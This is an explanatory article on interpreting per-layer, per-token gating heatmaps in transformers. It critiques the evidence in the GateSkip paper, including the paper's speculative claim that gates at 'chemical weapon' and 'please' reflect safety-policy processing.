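# Interpreting per-layer and per-token gating signals in small transformers: what heatmap evidence can and cannot establish

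## What gating signals are and how they become a heatmap

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer takes a text split into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a list of numbers, and revises those lists layer by layer until it can score every candidate for the next token. Some transformers also learn extra numbers, called gating signals, that scale parts of this computation. For example, a gating signal might multiply everything a layer contributes at a given token, or control how narrowly a layer concentrates on a few earlier tokens.

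Gating signals often have one value for every layer and token, so researchers plot them as a heatmap with a row per layer and a column per token, colouring each cell by its value. If row 4 is bright at nouns and row 9 at commas, a reader might conclude that layer 4 deals with nouns and layer 9 with punctuation. This is a claim of functional specialisation, which means that a component contributes more to one kind of computation than to others, and more to that computation than other components do. How far a heatmap can support such a claim depends on what the plotted number does inside the model, which varies considerably between designs.

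### The decoder transformer in outline

The models discussed here are mostly decoder-only transformers, which score the next token from the tokens before it. Interpretability research usually describes them in terms of the residual stream, and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the full description. The residual stream is a running vector h, one for each token position, and is a few hundred numbers long in a small model. It starts as the token's embedding, a learned vector from a lookup table, and each layer then adds two vectors to it.

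The first addition comes from the attention block, which moves information between positions. The block has several heads working in parallel. Each head computes a query vector q for the current token, and a key vector k and a value vector v for that token and every earlier one. The dot product q·k, divided by √d (d is the number of entries in k), gives a score for each of these tokens. A softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their total, which yields weights that sum to one. The head then takes the weighted sum of the value vectors and maps it back to the size of h.

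The second addition comes from the feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. One matrix expands the vector into a larger set of hidden units, a nonlinear function acts on each unit, and another matrix maps the result back to the original size. The block can therefore use information about another token only if an attention block has already brought that information to the position.

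Modern models also normalise the input to each block. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. RMSNorm, which Llama 2 uses, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Both methods give the block a rescaled copy of h and leave the residual stream itself unchanged.

After the last layer, a final matrix (the unembedding) converts h at the last position into logits, one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax converts the logits into probabilities. When only two candidate tokens matter, a convenient measure is the logit difference, which is one token's logit minus the other's. A difference of 1 makes the first token about 2.7 times as probable as the second, regardless of the other tokens' logits.

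*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) emphasizes that the residual stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all the blocks so far. Multiplying one block's output by a number therefore changes both the size of that block's term in the sum and the input of every later block.

### Gains, temperatures and feed-forward gates

The simplest gating signal is a gain. Write f for an attention or feed-forward block together with its normalisation. The ordinary update is h′ = h + f(h), and a gain g turns it into

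h′ = h + g · f(h)

At g = 1 the block contributes its full output, at 0.5 it contributes half, and at 0 it contributes nothing. To speed up training, Bachlechner, Majumder and colleagues (2020), in *ReZero is All You Need*, gave each layer one such number, shared by its attention and feed-forward blocks, and started it at zero so that an untrained network passes its input through unchanged. A 12-layer model reached the target loss 56% faster than the standard version. The learned gains averaged 0.09 in absolute value in the 12-layer model and 0.0185 in a 64-layer one, or roughly one divided by the number of layers. A gain of 0.1 is therefore typical in the 12-layer model but would be an outlier in the 64-layer one. Gains can also apply to single attention heads, as in the gated-attention study of the Qwen models.

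Attention temperature works earlier, on the scores, before any block has produced an output. The weights become

softmax(q·k / (τ√d))

with τ as the temperature. Take three earlier tokens whose scores, after the division by √d, are 2, 1 and 0. At τ = 1 they receive weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At τ = 0.5 the weights are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, and at τ = 2 they flatten to 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. The ranking stays the same throughout; only the concentration changes. Ram, Xia and Soatto (2025), in *Learning to Focus*, fixed τ for a whole model and found 0.4 the best of the values they tried at 2.7 billion parameters.

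Papers use "temperature" for different quantities, which makes plots easy to misread. In a second version of their model, Ram and colleagues learned the entire divisor τ√d as one number and held it between 5 and 10. With d = 128 the ordinary divisor √d is 11.31, so in the notation above τ ranges from about 0.44 to 0.88. In *Selective Attention*, Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2024) learned the inverse, a multiplier on the query, so a larger number means sharper attention. Their inverse temperature is the sum of a part that depends on the token, between −1 and 1, and a part that depends only on position, 1 + σ(α)·log n for the n-th token, where α is a learned parameter and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. If α is 0, the positional part rises from 1 at the first token to about 3.3 at the hundredth, so a heatmap row of the total would change steadily from left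 to right on any text.

The feed-forward gate comes in two forms. On the whole output it is a gain whose value depends on the current token's state:

h′ = h + g(h) · FFN(h)

where FFN is the feed-forward block and g(h) is typically σ(w·h + b), with learned w and b. The closest published relative is *Transponder*, the design in *From Transformer to Transponder* (2025), a preprint that had not gone through peer review. There a small network squeezes the input down to eight numbers, computes the gate from those, and scales the sigmoid so that the result lies between 0 and 2, with 1 as the neutral value. Gates of this kind on whole attention or feed-forward outputs did not help training in that study and sometimes destabilised it. Gates on the individual linear maps inside the blocks did help, and the final design uses those.

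The other form sits inside the block, on its hidden units. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) replaced the first half of the feed-forward block with a gated linear unit, a product of two linear maps of the same input, one of which passes through a nonlinearity. In the variant called SwiGLU, the block is

FFN(x) = (Swish(xW) ⊗ xV) W₂

where x is the normalised input, W, V and W₂ are learned matrices, ⊗ multiplies entry by entry, and Swish(z) = z·σ(z). Because there are now three matrices rather than two, the paper cut the number of hidden units by a third to keep the comparison fair. According to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026), the PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen families all adopted SwiGLU, so in this sense a great many ordinary language models contain feed-forward gates, thousands per layer.

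These inner gates can change the sign of a hidden unit's contribution as well as its size. Swish has no upper limit, and it dips below zero for mildly negative inputs, reaching a minimum of about −0.28. The other factor in the product, the unit's entry of xV, can also have either sign. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, point out that when the gate is strongly positive, the unit adds its output vector to the residual stream if that entry is positive and subtracts it if the entry is negative. A small negative gate value reverses the two cases, and they found neurons where this mattered. A single multiplier on the whole output changes only the length of the block's contribution. Gates on hidden units change the mixture of output vectors, so they also change the contribution's direction, which determines which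 next tokens become more or less likely.

Some designs fit none of these places exactly. In *Sigmoid Attention as a Better Substrate for Learned KV Cache Eviction* (Li, 2026), each layer computes a sigmoid gate per token to learn which tokens the model can drop from memory. The next layer's attention adds the gate's logarithm to the token's attention scores and multiplies the token's value vector by the gate. So a dark cell in Li's heatmap means that other positions take less from that token. A heatmap of feed-forward gates would look similar, but a dark cell there means that the token's own vector gets a smaller update.

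### Which values can vary by token

Bachlechner and colleagues' gain is static. Training sets one value per layer, which then multiplies the block's output at every token of every text. A layer-by-token heatmap of the gain would therefore show only horizontal stripes, the same for every text. The block's contribution, g·f(h), still differs between tokens because f(h) does. *Gating and Learnable Temperature for Graph Attention Mechanisms* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses both static and input-dependent signals, in networks that process graphs rather than text. Each layer has one static temperature, and each node computes a gate from its own features.

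A value can vary by token only if its formula uses the token's state. Ram and colleagues' learned temperature projects every token's vector to a number but then averages over all the tokens, which leaves one value per layer for each input. Its heatmap would also have stripes, but they would differ between prompts.

A gate can depend on the token only if its formula includes the hidden state, but including the state doesn't guarantee that the gate makes real use of it, so this has to be checked for each model. In g = σ(w·h + b), a w close to zero gives practically the same gate everywhere. Li's models start with w = 0 and b = 5, which puts every gate at 0.993, so any token pattern that appears later is a product of training. *Dynamic layer selection in decoder-only transformers* (2024) trained small controllers to decide which of the 24 layers of OPT-350M, a 350-million-parameter language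 model, to skip. Controllers with access to the token's hidden state did about as well as controllers that received a fixed input, except when the budget allowed around 16 layers. At most budgets, then, the gates received the hidden state but made little real use of it. In *Transponder*, by contrast, replacing the token-dependent gates with static ones lost much of the improvement at every model size.

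Gates also differ in how many numbers they contain. A scalar gate has one number for the whole vector, while a vector gate has one for each channel, or entry, of the vector it multiplies. *Neuromodulation Gated Transformer* (Knowles, Bensemann and colleagues, 2023) is an early example of a vector gate. It added a gating block of three extra layers after layer 21 of BERT-large, an older model that processes a whole sentence at once. The block produced a value from 0 to 1 for every channel and multiplied the layer's full output by these values. That output included the residual stream, so the gate scaled down earlier layers' contributions along with the latest one. The improvement was small and not statistically significant.

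| Design | What the signal scales | Values | Varies by token? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bachlechner and colleagues | Attention and feed-forward output | One per layer | No |
| Ram and colleagues, fixed | Attention scores | One per model | No |
| Ram and colleagues, learned | Attention scores | One per layer and input | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Queries and value vectors | Scalar per token | Yes |
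| *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* | Feed-forward hidden units | One per hidden unit and token | Yes |
| *From Transformer to Transponder*, final design | Output of each linear map | Scalar and vector per token | Yes |
| Li | The token's scores and values in the next layer | Scalar per layer and token | Yes |
| Knowles and colleagues | Full output of one layer | Vector per token | Yes |

### From recorded values to a picture

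Making the heatmap takes one forward pass, a single run of the model over a text. The researcher attaches a few lines of code to each gate that copy its value as the model computes it. Six layers and five tokens give 30 numbers for a scalar gate. In a decoder the value at a token normally depends on that token and the ones before it, so extending the text on the right adds columns and leaves the old ones as they were. (Ram and colleagues' averaged temperature is an exception.)

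Each heatmap cell can show only one value, so a vector gate is usually averaged over its channels, which can lose most of the information. A gate with half its channels at 0.1 and half at 0.9 has the same average as a gate with every channel at 0.5, although the first keeps some features nearly whole and almost removes others. In *Transponder*, one token in layer 5 had very large gate values across all channels, while one channel in layer 11 had very large values across the tokens. Averaging over channels would show the first pattern as a bright cell but the second only as a slightly lighter row. The average is even less informative for SwiGLU gates, because positive and negative values cancel and a few very large ones can outweigh the rest. The alternative is to drop the layer axis. *Rodimus* (2024) plotted channels against tokens for a single layer, which keeps the detail but requires a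 separate plot for each layer.

The last choice is the colour scale. On a scale from 0 to 1, cells holding 0.80 and 0.40 sit 80% and 40% of the way up and get moderately different shades. On a scale from 0.35 to 0.85, which plotting software might choose to fit the data, they sit at 90% and 10% and look like opposites. Some signals can be negative, and plotting their absolute values, as Bachlechner and colleagues did, hides the sign. With temperatures, it also matters whether bright means a high temperature (diffuse attention) or a low one. Zhang and colleagues shaded the words of a quotation by temperature, with darker shades for lower temperatures, which mean narrower attention. Li coloured high gates green and low gates red for five short prompts, and used the heatmaps only as illustrations, not for measurement.

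Bachlechner and colleagues' heatmap has layers on one axis and training steps on the other. Not every grid of layers and tokens plots a gating signal. *InTraVisTo* (2025), a visualisation tool, draws a row per layer and a column per token, but its colours can show the probability of the token decoded from each hidden state, the uncertainty of that prediction, or the size of the feed-forward block's contribution relative to the residual stream it joins. The last measures what the block added, whereas a gate value is only the factor that multiplied the block's output.

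### Small models, and one invented one

"Small" models in this literature range from toy models like those of Elhage and colleagues, which have at most two layers and no feed-forward blocks, to models with a few hundred million parameters. The models in *Transponder* have 60 to 250 million parameters, and Li's have 12 layers and the dimensions of the smallest GPT-2. Ram and colleagues' models have 400 million to 9.5 billion parameters, and most are larger than this range.

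Researchers use small models largely because retraining them takes little compute. Finding out whether a pattern comes from the data, the gate or some other part of the architecture requires training more models that differ in one respect. Li trained eight to separate the effects of attention type, gate and position encoding. Small models also have few enough gates to test exhaustively. With 30 gates, a researcher can change each in turn, and then all 435 pairs, in very little time. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so one gate per layer for each token of a thousand-token prompt would make 96,000 gates and over four billion pairs. However, findings from small models may not carry over to large ones. Elhage and colleagues expected their toy results to remain at least partially relevant to large models.

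This example uses an imaginary model and invented numbers to make the inference from heatmap to claim easier to follow. The model has six layers. In each layer, every token has one scalar gate, a sigmoid of the token's state, that multiplies the feed-forward block's whole output. This type of gate did poorly in *Transponder*, but it suits the example because each heatmap cell shows a single gate value rather than an average.

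In this constructed example, the input is "The keys to the cabinet", and the model should give "are" a higher logit than "is" because the verb has to agree with "keys", even though the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. Ferrando and colleagues open their survey with a similar puzzle about why a model continues "A report about the Impressionists" with "has" instead of "have". Success in the constructed example means a positive logit difference ("are" minus "is") at the last token.

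At "cabinet", the heatmap shows a gate of 0.80 in layer 4 and 0.40 in layer 6. The layer-4 gate averages 0.50 over ordinary text. Someone sees the bright cell in row 4, at the position from which the model must predict the verb, and proposes that layer 4's feed-forward block handles subject-verb agreement.

For that to be true, several things the heatmap doesn't show must also be true. Some attention head in layers 1 to 4 must have copied the information that "keys" is plural to the "cabinet" position, since the feed-forward block there has no other access to it. The block's output must then make "are" more likely relative to "is", directly or through layers 5 and 6. It must also contribute more to agreement than to other kinds of prediction, and more to agreement than the other blocks do. The recorded value establishes that the model multiplied the block's output by 0.80, which is 1.6 times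 the layer's average factor, but the value would still be 0.80 if that output favoured "is".

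## What a gate heatmap is claimed to show

Researchers use gate heatmaps to support claims of very different strength. The table lists four, using the constructed example in which layer 4's feed-forward gate was 0.80 at the token "cabinet".

| Claim | In the constructed example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Record: the gate took these values on this input | Layer 4's gate is 0.80 at "cabinet" | One forward pass |
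| Regularity: the gate does so across inputs | Layer 4's gate is high wherever a verb must agree with a distant subject | Values from many texts, including texts without that property |
| Effect: the values affect the output | Lowering the gate from 0.80 to 0.50 shrinks the logit difference between "are" and "is" | An intervention that changes the gate, keeps the input fixed and measures the output |
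| Function: the layer has a specific role | Layer 4's feed-forward block handles agreement | Interventions in which the layer matters more to agreement than to other predictions, and more than other layers do |

A gate can follow a regular pattern without affecting the model's predictions. For example, it could be high at every noun in a large corpus while the block's output at nouns changes no prediction. A gate could also determine which verb the model predicts in one sentence without following any pattern across sentences. Collecting more texts can therefore strengthen the evidence that a pattern is regular, but it can't show that the gate affects predictions.

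*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point using Judea Pearl's hierarchy of associations, results of interventions, and counterfactuals (what would have happened on one particular input if an internal value had been different). Evidence at one level does not support claims at a higher level. For example, if a layer's activations predict whether a model will refuse a request, refusal can be decoded from that layer, but the layer may not compute it. An earlier layer might encode something else that influences both the activations and the refusal. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, about half could be read as stronger than their evidence. Joshi and colleagues attribute this more to unsettled vocabulary than to unreliable findings.

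One remedy is to state the assumptions that connect the evidence to the claim. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, found no section on such assumptions in any of the ten papers they audited. A second audit of 30 papers by two human coders had a similar result. For gate heatmaps, the crucial assumption is usually that a high gate value marks an important computation.

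### What the picture settles alone

A single heatmap can settle some questions if the reader has the numbers as well as the colours. Two different values in one row prove that the gate isn't static. Equal values prove less, because the gate might vary on another text. The numbers also show whether a scalar gate is saturated, meaning so close to 0 or 1 that changes in the token's state hardly move it. If a scalar gate is practically 0, the block adds almost nothing at that token, which almost rules out a role for the block there.

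One cell can also refute a universal claim. In the constructed example, layer 6's gate of 0.40 at "cabinet" refutes the claim that every layer's gate stays above 0.5 at nouns.

### How GateSkip works

*What Layers When* (Laitenberger, Kopiczko et al., 2025; ICLR 2026) makes all four kinds of claims about one family of gates. Its method, GateSkip, saves computation by letting some tokens skip some layers, and the gates determine which tokens skip. Most of the experiments add gates to Llama-3.2-1B, a pretrained language model from Meta with 1.24 billion parameters.

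Each attention block and each feed-forward block gets a gate on its output:

h′ = h + g(h) ⊙ o, with g(h) = σ(Wh + b)

Here o is the block's output, W is a learned square matrix and b is a learned vector. The gate scales each channel separately, by an amount that varies by token. As in Li's gates, W starts close to zero and every entry of b starts at 5. Every gate value therefore starts near 0.993, and the modified model initially behaves almost exactly like the original.

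Training then minimises the usual prediction loss plus 0.1 times a penalty on the gates. The main text defines this penalty with an L2 norm, while the pseudocode uses the mean absolute value, which for positive gates is the average gate value. Under either definition, a lower gate makes the penalty smaller, so training lowers a gate unless that hurts accuracy too much. Training updates Llama's own weights at the same time.

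GateSkip decides which tokens skip a layer by averaging each token's gate over its channels and ranking the tokens by that average. The model processes a set share of the tokens, starting with the highest-ranked, and copies the remaining tokens' vectors to the next layer unchanged. During training, this share falls from 100% to 80% so that the model adapts to skipping. The heatmaps plot the same average that the model uses to rank tokens.

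The argument for treating the average as an importance score depends on the penalty. If every gate is penalized, a gate should stay high only where the block's output helps enough to offset the penalty. This reasoning has gaps. In the pseudocode's version, a further unit of gate adds the same penalty at every token, so training pushes each gate towards the point where a little more output would no longer help enough to offset the added penalty. That point doesn't measure how much the output helps in total. The gates also can't settle independently at each token, because the same W and b compute all of them. And since Llama's weights train too, a block could double its output while its gate halves, which would lower the penalty and leave the block's contribution unchanged.

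Laitenberger and colleagues refer to 24 layers and calculate the gates' size with a residual stream 1,024 numbers wide, but Meta released Llama-3.2-1B with 16 layers and a width of 2,048. The row for layer 13, counting from 0, therefore shows the third-from-last layer. With the released dimensions, separate gates for every block add about 11% to the model's parameters, rather than the 4% in the paper.

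The paper's heatmaps also come from two versions of GateSkip. The heatmaps of individual prompts use shared gates, with one W and b for all the attention blocks and another pair for all the feed-forward blocks. The analysis by token type uses the default version, in which every block has its own gate. With shared gates, the layers share gate weights, so two rows can differ only because the token's state differs between layers. A bright row in one version therefore can't be used to confirm a bright row in the other.

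### From one word problem to three datasets

The first heatmap covers a single prompt, a word problem in which Joe sells 5 of his 20 horses for $200 each. Laitenberger and colleagues report three patterns. The beginning-of-sequence token (a marker placed before the text) and the punctuation have very high gates in every layer. Function words such as prepositions and articles have lower gates than content words, especially in later layers. The first layer's gates are high at all tokens, while deeper layers are more selective. These patterns are unobjectionable as descriptions of this prompt, but they are general only if they also hold for other texts, and the researchers tested this for some of the patterns.

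For the first token, they recorded gates over the test sets of GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions) and the validation set of PIQA (everyday physical reasoning), then averaged the gates for each vocabulary item over all layers and occurrences. The beginning-of-sequence token had the highest average, about 0.01 above the next item, while the gaps between consecutive items in the rest of the top ten were below 0.001. It also ranked first when the model skipped 30% of tokens.

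This supports a claim of regularity, but more data doesn't make the first token's gate value more reliable. In a decoder the first token can attend only to itself, so its state and gate at a given layer are the same in every text. The three datasets do show that no other vocabulary item has such a high average. Because that average is taken over layers, it doesn't show whether the first token has the highest gate value in every layer, as it seemed to in the word problem.

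Laitenberger and colleagues go further and argue that the high gate casts doubt on the idea that models use the first token as an attention sink, placing excess attention there because the token carries little meaning. But the gate scales what the blocks add to the first token's own vector, whereas a sink is defined by how much other tokens attend to it. A model that uses the first token as a sink may still need to build up that token's vector in a particular way, which could explain the high gate. The paper presents its alternative explanations, such as the first token serving as a reference point for the context, as hypotheses.

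### Which layers, and for which words

The analysis by token type covers a whole evaluation run. It sorts the tokens in the model's written-out reasoning into prepositions, numbers, verbs and nouns, and compares them with tokens outside the reasoning. Among the attention blocks, layer 0 has by far the highest gates and layer 13 the lowest. Gates are also high in layers 6 to 9, the middle of the 16-layer model. Numbers stand out in these middle layers, and prepositions have lower gates than the other types throughout.

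These are regularities, and the result for prepositions has more support than the word problem alone could provide. This analysis has no separate category for punctuation, so it can't be used to check the claim about punctuation. The tentative suggestion that layers 6 to 9 may perform more abstract semantic operations is a claim about function, but the evidence for it is only a regularity. High gvalues at numbers would also fit a layer that copies digits or one that tracks the position in a calculation.

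The high values in layer 0 might show that training left its attention gate near its starting point, not that the layer is especially important. This gate receives the token's embedding before any block has added to it. If the entries of the embedding are small, Wh is close to zero and the gate depends almost entirely on b, which started at 5. Reporting the learned values of b would help to distinguish between these explanations.

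The feed-forward gates are high almost everywhere, and Laitenberger and colleagues conclude that nearly every token needs all the feed-forward blocks. This is a claim about the blocks' effect, and one of their interventions bears on it. At 15% saved computation, average accuracy on tasks where the model writes out its answer fell from 26.8% to 7.8% when GateSkip could skip only feed-forward blocks, and to 14.9% when it could skip only attention blocks. This shows that the feed-forward blocks matter as a group, but not that each one matters at nearly every token. Laitenberger and colleagues also note that the uniform gates fit the hypothesis that feed-forward blocks store knowledge. However, uniform gates would fit almost any function that every token uses.

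### Differences of a few thousandths

In these readings, "high" and "low" can refer to tiny differences. Laitenberger and colleagues plotted the distribution of channel averages over the PIQA validation set. In attention layer 13, the distribution peaks near 0.685, 0.692 and 0.702. The average multiplier is only 2.5% larger at 0.702 than at 0.685. Other layers have similar narrow peaks, shifted by 0.002 to 0.005. Training had lowered the gates by about 0.3 from their starting value at all these tokens, which is much larger than the differences between tokens.

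Gate values of 0.685 and 0.702 are about four shades apart on a 256-level colour scale from 0 to 1, and most readers would see no difference. On a scale from 0.68 to 0.705, the same values sit at 20% and 88% of the range and look like a weak gate and a strong one. Stretching the scale is legitimate, since the pattern would otherwise be invisible, but the caption should then give the range.

Small differences can still be useful, because the skipping rule depends only on rank. Suppose five tokens have averages of 0.684, 0.686, 0.692, 0.701 and 0.703, and the model may process four of them. It skips the token at 0.684, and would do so whatever the size of the gaps. That token's multiplier drops from about 0.68 to 0, while the token at 0.686, only 0.002 higher, keeps its full gated update. With peaks this narrow, a single cut-off could skip every token in one layer and none in another, so GateSkip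 sets a separate threshold for each layer.

Laitenberger and colleagues call the two lower peaks the "skip" region and the upper one the "keep" mode, and suggest that the lower two contain different classes of easy tokens. These labels are an interpretation of the measured peaks, because the model skips whatever share the user sets, regardless of where the peaks are. At 15% savings it skips the lowest 15%, even if the boundary falls in the middle of a peak. Listing the tokens in each peak would be a simple first test of whether they form classes.

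The paper also describes the sigmoid as already saturated in this range, but 0.69 is an average over 2,048 channels and cannot establish that. If every channel were near 0.69, the sigmoid would not be saturated, because its slope there is 0.69 × 0.31 ≈ 0.21, close to the maximum of 0.25 and far above the slope of about 0.007 at the starting value of 0.993. The same average could also come from 69% of channels near 1 and the rest near 0, in which case nearly every channel would be saturated. The observation that no gates collapse to zero has the same problem, since the distribution shows only that no token's average collapses, and individual channels may.

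### "Chemical weapon" and "please"

Laitenberger and colleagues base their boldest interpretations on a second prompt, in which the user wants to build a chemical weapon and politely asks for step-by-step instructions. The gates are highest at "chemical weapon" and "please". They infer that the model transforms these tokens the most and needs the most computation for them, and speculate that it may be weighing the request against its politeness. They also propose that unusually high gates mark text the model treats as relevant to its safety policy, and that developers could use the gates to check refusals or to stop harmful requests in a jailbroken model.

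High gate values in a heatmap of one prompt don't show that the model does more computation at those tokens. Unless the model skips blocks, every block does the same amount of computation at every token, and the gate multiplies the block's output afterwards. How much the block changes the token's representation depends on the gate and on the size and direction of that output, which the heatmap doesn't show.

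The policy interpretation has even less support. The paper says that the model would likely refuse the request but reports no response. The heatmap comes from the base version of Llama-3.2-1B, with gates added and some fine-tuning. Meta trained a separate Instruct version to follow instructions and decline harmful requests, so the base version may have no refusal policy. In Joshi and colleagues' example, even the modest claim that refusal can be decoded from a layer requires many prompts with recorded refusals and compliances, whereas the heatmap covers a single prompt with no measured response.

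There are ordinary explanations too. "Chemical" and "weapon" are content words, which already had higher gates than function words in the problem about horses, and "please" opens a sentence. Changing "weapon" to "sensor" would show whether the harmful meaning affects the gates.

According to Laitenberger and colleagues, gate averages show "unequivocally" where in a text the model needs to do the most processing. The averages do show which tokens have the highest gates, but saying that the model needs to process a token is a claim about effect, namely that its output would suffer otherwise. The paper's own results suggest caution about that claim. On a version of PIQA in which the model writes out its answer, accuracy rose from 14.3% at full computation to 29.8% when GateSkip skipped enough tokens to save 25%. Some of the updates that the gates had let through were therefore making the answers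 worse.

### Gate-ranked against random skipping

The strongest evidence that the gates carry useful information is Laitenberger and colleagues' comparison of GateSkip with a baseline that skips randomly chosen tokens at each layer. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, on GSM8K and CommonsenseQA when the model writes out its reasoning. The last two rows come from a separate set of ablations, in which standard GateSkip scored 26.8 at full computation and 23.2 with 15% of computation saved.

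| Model | Nothing saved | 5% saved | 15% saved | 25% saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Llama without gates | 31.0 | – | – | – |
| Random skipping | – | 10.3 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| GateSkip | 23.5 | 23.1 | 22.1 | 17.7 |
| Gates trained on a frozen Llama | 14.9 | 14.1 | 12.7 | 12.6 |
| Gates at the entrance of each block | 21.1 | 5.5 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

With 15% less computation, GateSkip scores 22.1, compared with 1.7 for random skipping. GateSkip's score is 94% of its accuracy at full computation, but only 71% of the accuracy Llama achieves without gates.

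The comparison may be unfair, because GateSkip was trained with skipping and the random baseline may not have been. The paper says that all baselines used the same data and hyperparameters, but not that the random baseline was trained with skipping. That baseline also has no separate score at full computation, which suggests that it is the ordinary fine-tuned Llama with skipping switched on only for the test. If so, the gap between 22.1 and 1.7 combines the benefit of a good ranking with the benefit of training with skipping. The cleanest control would be to skip random tokens in the trained GateSkip model.

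The experiment with a frozen Llama nearly separates the effect of the gates' ranking from the effect of Llama adapting to skipping. The researchers fine-tuned Llama on the same data, froze its weights and trained only the gates, so Llama could not learn to tolerate skipping. With 15% of computation saved, the frozen model kept 85% of its full-computation accuracy, compared with 87% for standard GateSkip in the same ablations. Most of the frozen model's loss in accuracy is already present when nothing is skipped, so on these tasks the ranking seems to work nearly as well without adaptation. The researchers instead cite the frozen model's lower scores as evidence that adapting Llama plays a major role in skipping. On multiple-choice tests, which are scored by the likelihood of each answer, the frozen model did worse at 30% saved, with 26.7% against 32.7% for standard GateSkip.

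Training with skipping doesn't seem to be enough on its own, either. With the gates at the entrance of each block, accuracy fell to 5.5% at only 5% saved, although nothing in the paper suggests that this version trained on a different skipping schedule. Together, these results make it likely that the ranking accounts for much of GateSkip's advantage over random skipping.

Part of that advantage could come from the first token alone. If the random baseline skips 15% of tokens at each of 16 layers, it has a 93% chance of skipping the first token at least once. GateSkip would rarely skip it if the separate gates rank it as highly as the shared ones do. Exempting the first token from random skipping would show how much of the advantage remains.

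*Learning to Skip for Language Modeling* (Zeng, Du and colleagues, 2023) compared a learned router with random gating that let through the same share of tokens. The router, a small component that decides whether each token goes through a layer, did better, but random gating is a fairly weak baseline. In *Learning to Skip the Middle Layers of Transformers* (2025), a learned gate that skipped a span of middle layers gave no better trade-off between loss and computation than ordinary models with fewer layers.

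A good ranking supports a claim of effect for the skipping rule as a whole, namely that its choice of tokens to skip affects how often the model answers correctly. It doesn't identify what any layer does. The scores combine decisions from all 16 layers, so a few layers with good rankings could compensate for others with poor ones. A token can also rank low at a layer because the layer's work is irrelevant to it, because an earlier layer has already done that work, or because the update would be harmful. Gates shared across layers provide most of the benefit of separate ones. At 15% saved, shared gates scored 20.7% and separate gates 23.2%, and shared gates did slightly better on the multiple-choice tests.

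## Making gate values comparable across layers and tokens

The effect of a gate value depends on what it multiplies. In the constructed example, suppose the feed-forward block's output at "cabinet", before gating, has a length (Euclidean norm, ‖·‖) of 10 in layer 4 and 30 in layer 6. Layer 4's gate of 0.80 reduces the length to 8, and layer 6's gate of 0.40 reduces it to 12. Layer 6 therefore adds the longer vector to the residual stream, even though its heatmap cell is darker.

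Measuring each addition relative to the vector it is added to reverses the order again. Suppose the residual stream at "cabinet" has a length of 20 just before layer 4's addition and 60 just before layer 6's.

| At "cabinet" (invented numbers) | Layer 4 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Gate | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Norm of the block's output before gating | 10 | 30 |
| Norm of the gated output | 8 | 12 |
| Norm of the residual stream it joins | 20 | 60 |
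| Gated output relative to the residual stream | 0.40 | 0.20 |

A heatmap of any of these rows would be accurate, but the claim "layer 4 does more here" is true for the first and last rows and false for the third.

### Measuring the gated output

Measuring the scaled vector rather than the scaling factor alone comes from work on attention. Each token contributes an attention weight α times a transformed vector f(x) to a head's output, but many studies had treated α alone as the size of that contribution. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues measured ‖αf(x)‖ instead in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020), and called this norm-based analysis.

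Across 992 passages from Wikipedia, BERT's attention heads gave very large weights to the separator token, which marks the end of a passage, but f(x), the vector that the weight multiplies, was short there. The rank correlation between the weight and the length of f(x) was −0.69 for separators, so the two largely cancel and the token contributes little. BERT also makes f(x) shorter for common words. Word frequency correlated strongly with the length of f(x) and practically not at all with the attention weight, so a heatmap of weights would not show this.

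A heatmap of gates, like a heatmap of attention weights, doesn't show the size of the vectors being scaled. A gate might be high at commas only because the block's output there has a small norm.

Norms do not measure usefulness, however, as one of Kobayashi and colleagues' own experiments shows. They used a German-to-English translation model to match English words with their German sources, and measured the error against a reference. When they matched the English word the model had just read, the layer with the highest average norm also had the lowest error, 25.0. When they matched the word the model was about to produce, the highest-norm layer had an error of 83.0, compared with 41.4 for the best layer and 62.9 for the average layer.

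### Dividing by the residual stream

Later blocks read a normalised copy of the residual stream, so a block's addition affects them mainly by changing the stream's direction. An addition of a given size can turn a long vector less than a short one. In the constructed example, layer 4's addition can turn the residual stream by at most 24 degrees and layer 6's by at most 12.

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, applied this ratio to Llama 3.1 70B, using ten mathematics problems. They divided the norm of each feed-forward output by the norm of the residual stream it joins, as in the table above. The ratio was fairly steady through the first half of the model, dropped sharply near the middle and rose again in the last few layers. *InTraVisTo* uses a slightly different formula, in which the block's own norm is also part of the denominator:

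‖output‖ / (‖output‖ + ‖residual stream‖)

This gives 0.29 and 0.17 in the constructed example instead of 0.40 and 0.20. Both formulas always produce the same order, but their values aren't interchangeable, so a caption should give the formula.

The residual stream tends to grow with depth because adding a vector shortens it only if that vector points sufficiently backwards. Adding a vector of length 8 to one of length 20 gives a length of 28 if they point in the same direction, and about 21.5 if they are at right angles. Figliolia and Millidge (2026) argue in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* that it is hard for later layers' outputs to keep pace with this growth. Those layers would need larger weights, but weight decay, a standard part of training that constantly shrinks the weights, discourages that. So the same gate value will often mean a smaller relative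 change in a late layer than in an early one.

The problem also affects comparisons between tokens in one row. Figliolia and Millidge point out that normalisation removes the length of a token's vector from the block's input, so the block can't adapt its output to that length. Two tokens with the same direction but different lengths get practically the same output and the same gate, so the token with the longer vector changes proportionally less.

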